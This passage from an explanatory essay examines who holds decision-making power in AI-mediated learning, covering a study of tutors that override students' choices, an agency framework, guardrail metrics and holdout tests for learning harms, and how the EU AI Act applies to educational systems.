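The third row is (post − pre) / (1 − pre), where *pre* and *post* are test scores between 0 and 1. It measures a student's improvement as a fraction of the most they could have improved.

The learning results tentatively favour imitation. The differences among the three groups were not statistically significant overall, but the imitation group did better on one of five learning measures than the group whose system maximised gain (p = 0.048, one-sided test). Islam excluded students with perfect scores on the first test, which left only 26 or 27 per group, and 11 of those in the random group came from the previous year's course.

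The imitation group also spent significantly longer in the tutor than the other group with a choice. Islam counts this as a benefit because students decided for themselves how long to stay. But the imitation group spent 37% more time for a 41% larger gain, so they learned about the same amount per hour. The extra hours may have been worthwhile, but they leave a student less time for other coursework. A company that judged the systems by time alone would have ranked random assignment above the system that maximised gain, although students on random assignment appeared to learn less.

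The study had no group whose choices were never overruled, so it can't show whether overruling students helped them. It does show that choosing a format on screen can have little effect on what a student gets. The system that maximised gain never let a student work through a problem with the tutor, overriding all 123 requests to do so. It overruled every choice made by 12 of its 39 students. Islam recommends reporting how often a system overrides students, and which formats they get, alongside the learning results.

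Being overruled may also change what students choose. Both groups made similar choices on the first problem, but over the next nine, students with the imitation system chose to work alone 63% of the time, compared with 42% in the other group. A platform that later used those choices as evidence of students' preferences would partly be measuring the effects of its own overrides.

### Who decides what

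A choice on the screen may therefore carry no authority. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* proposes a method for finding out who does have it, the Agency Allocation Framework. It defines agency by who can start, veto or override a decision about learning, and it examines one decision at a time in five steps. Applied to a late streak warning for a child, the steps might go like this:

1. **Specify the decision.** Should the app send this child a message at 10 pm?
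2. **Identify who takes part.** Employees write the messages and set the reward, an algorithm picks one, and a parent can turn them off.
3. **Describe how the options are arranged.** The warnings are on by default, and the switch is three screens deep.
4. **State the evidence and who is accountable.** The company logs completed lessons but not lost sleep, and no named person answers for the sleep.
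5. **Set the period for judging results.** The algorithm gets its reward within two hours, but tiredness or a loss of interest may take months to appear.

Parents formally have a veto, but most families end up with the default. In the framework's example, a student gets stuck on a problem. A prominent hint button shifts control towards the tutor, even though the student can ignore it. The screen doesn't offer asking a teacher or taking a break, so the software doesn't recognise either as an option.

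The framework doesn't settle who should decide, and more choice isn't always better for learners. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, giving people learning Python programming more control and information increased their motivation but not their learning, perhaps because the decisions were an extra burden. The framework is most useful before a product launches, when a team can still name an accountable person and choose a period long enough to detect the harm it is worried about.

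### Deciding what to release

Reviewers who control releases can remove an option for everyone or change the reward. In an experiment review, they read the proposed versions before a test and the results afterwards. They should see the actual messages, separate results for children and adults, and the number of people who turned off notifications.

A guardrail metric turns part of this review into a rule. Suppose a company will release a change only if it raises daily use and does not lower test scores by more than a margin *m*. A new lesson format raises daily use by 2%. Its estimated effect on test scores is −0.03 standard deviations, give or take 0.06, so the true effect could be anywhere from −0.09 to +0.03.

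Whether the format passes depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company blocks only changes with a statistically significant loss of learning, the format passes, because the range includes zero. If it requires evidence that any loss is smaller than *m*, with *m* set at 0.02, the format fails until a larger test narrows the range. Under the weaker rule, a poor learning test makes it easier to release harmful changes. The stricter rule gives the company a reason to improve the test, though it also delays many harmless changes.

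Small learning losses are hard to detect mainly because few people take tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the measure. Suppose half of users practise on a given day and a change raises that to 51%. Then σ² is 0.25 and δ is 0.01, so each group needs about 39,000 people. Now suppose the same change lowers test scores by 0.02 standard deviations, a third of what practice on Khan Academy added in a year in the Tennessee trial. Then σ is 1 and δ is 0.02, so each group again needs about 39,000.

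But the app logs practice for everyone, while perhaps 5% of users agree to take a test. The company would need about 785,000 users in each group to get enough test scores. If it stopped at 39,000 users per group, it would usually detect the engagement gain, but it would have fewer than 2,000 scores per group and would find a statistically significant learning loss only about 9% of the time.

A test at the start reduces the problem because it accounts for what people already knew. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the required number falls by 64%, to about 14,000 scores per group. The company could also pay a random sample of users, including people who have stopped using the app, to take the tests.

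Some harms are too small to detect one change at a time. Sixty changes that each lowered test scores by 0.002 standard deviations would pass almost any guardrail, but together they would lower them by 0.12 if the effects add up. A company can catch this with a holdout, a random group that stays on the old version for a year while everyone else gets the changes. Detecting a difference of 0.12 takes only about 1,100 test scores per group. A holdout could also reveal effects on sleep or motivation that build up over months, if the company asks about them. It wouldn't show which changes caused the harm, and people in the holdout would have to wait for any real improvements.

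Reviewers also need to be free to say no. Under a bonus like Duolingo's, an employee with a veto could lose money by using it. The former Duolingo employee's account suggests that staff may resist such an incentive, but outsiders can't check whether they do. A company could give the veto to someone whose pay doesn't depend on engagement, and record every time an executive overrules that person. Teachers can face a similar conflict if their school judges them by completion rates on the platform's dashboard.

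### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a company must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A school that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every message.

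In education, the high-risk list covers four uses:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

Adding an approval button for teachers does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect a system's classification but is necessary for compliance. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that this exemption does not cover systems that profile people. An adaptive tutor that builds a profile of each pupil therefore could not use it.

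An engagement recommender may fall outside the high-risk rules. A reminder system like Duolingo's predicts whether someone will come back and does not evaluate what they have learned, so it doesn't match any of the four uses. It may profile people, but profiling matters only for systems already on the list. A tutor that a school assigns probably counts as high-risk if it marks pupils' answers and uses the results to choose their next exercises, even if it picks exercises partly to keep pupils in the app. The same tutor in a language app that an adult uses at home probably doesn't, because the list mainly covers education in institutions.

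The Act's bans apply whether or not a system is high-risk. One forbids AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so a school's AI tutor may not use a webcam to detect boredom, but it may still infer frustration from what a pupil types. An app used privately at home seems to fall outside this ban, even though a school could not require pupils to use the same feature.

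The Act also prohibits AI that manipulates people or exploits their age, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban would be hard to apply to a nightly reminder that slightly irritates many children. The case would be much stronger against a companion-like tutor that led a vulnerable child to stop sleeping or attending school.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems in education have not yet started. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to AiActs' *EU AI Act Compliance & Risk Assessment Tool*. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are still in draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

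Even then, the oversight duty will mainly help the people who watch or override a system in use. It won't give a teacher a vote on the vendor's reward function or next release. The Act's separate risk-management duty comes closer to release review. It requires the maker of a high-risk system to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. A vendor could meet that duty partly with a learning guardrail and a year-long holdout, but the Act doesn't specifically require either.
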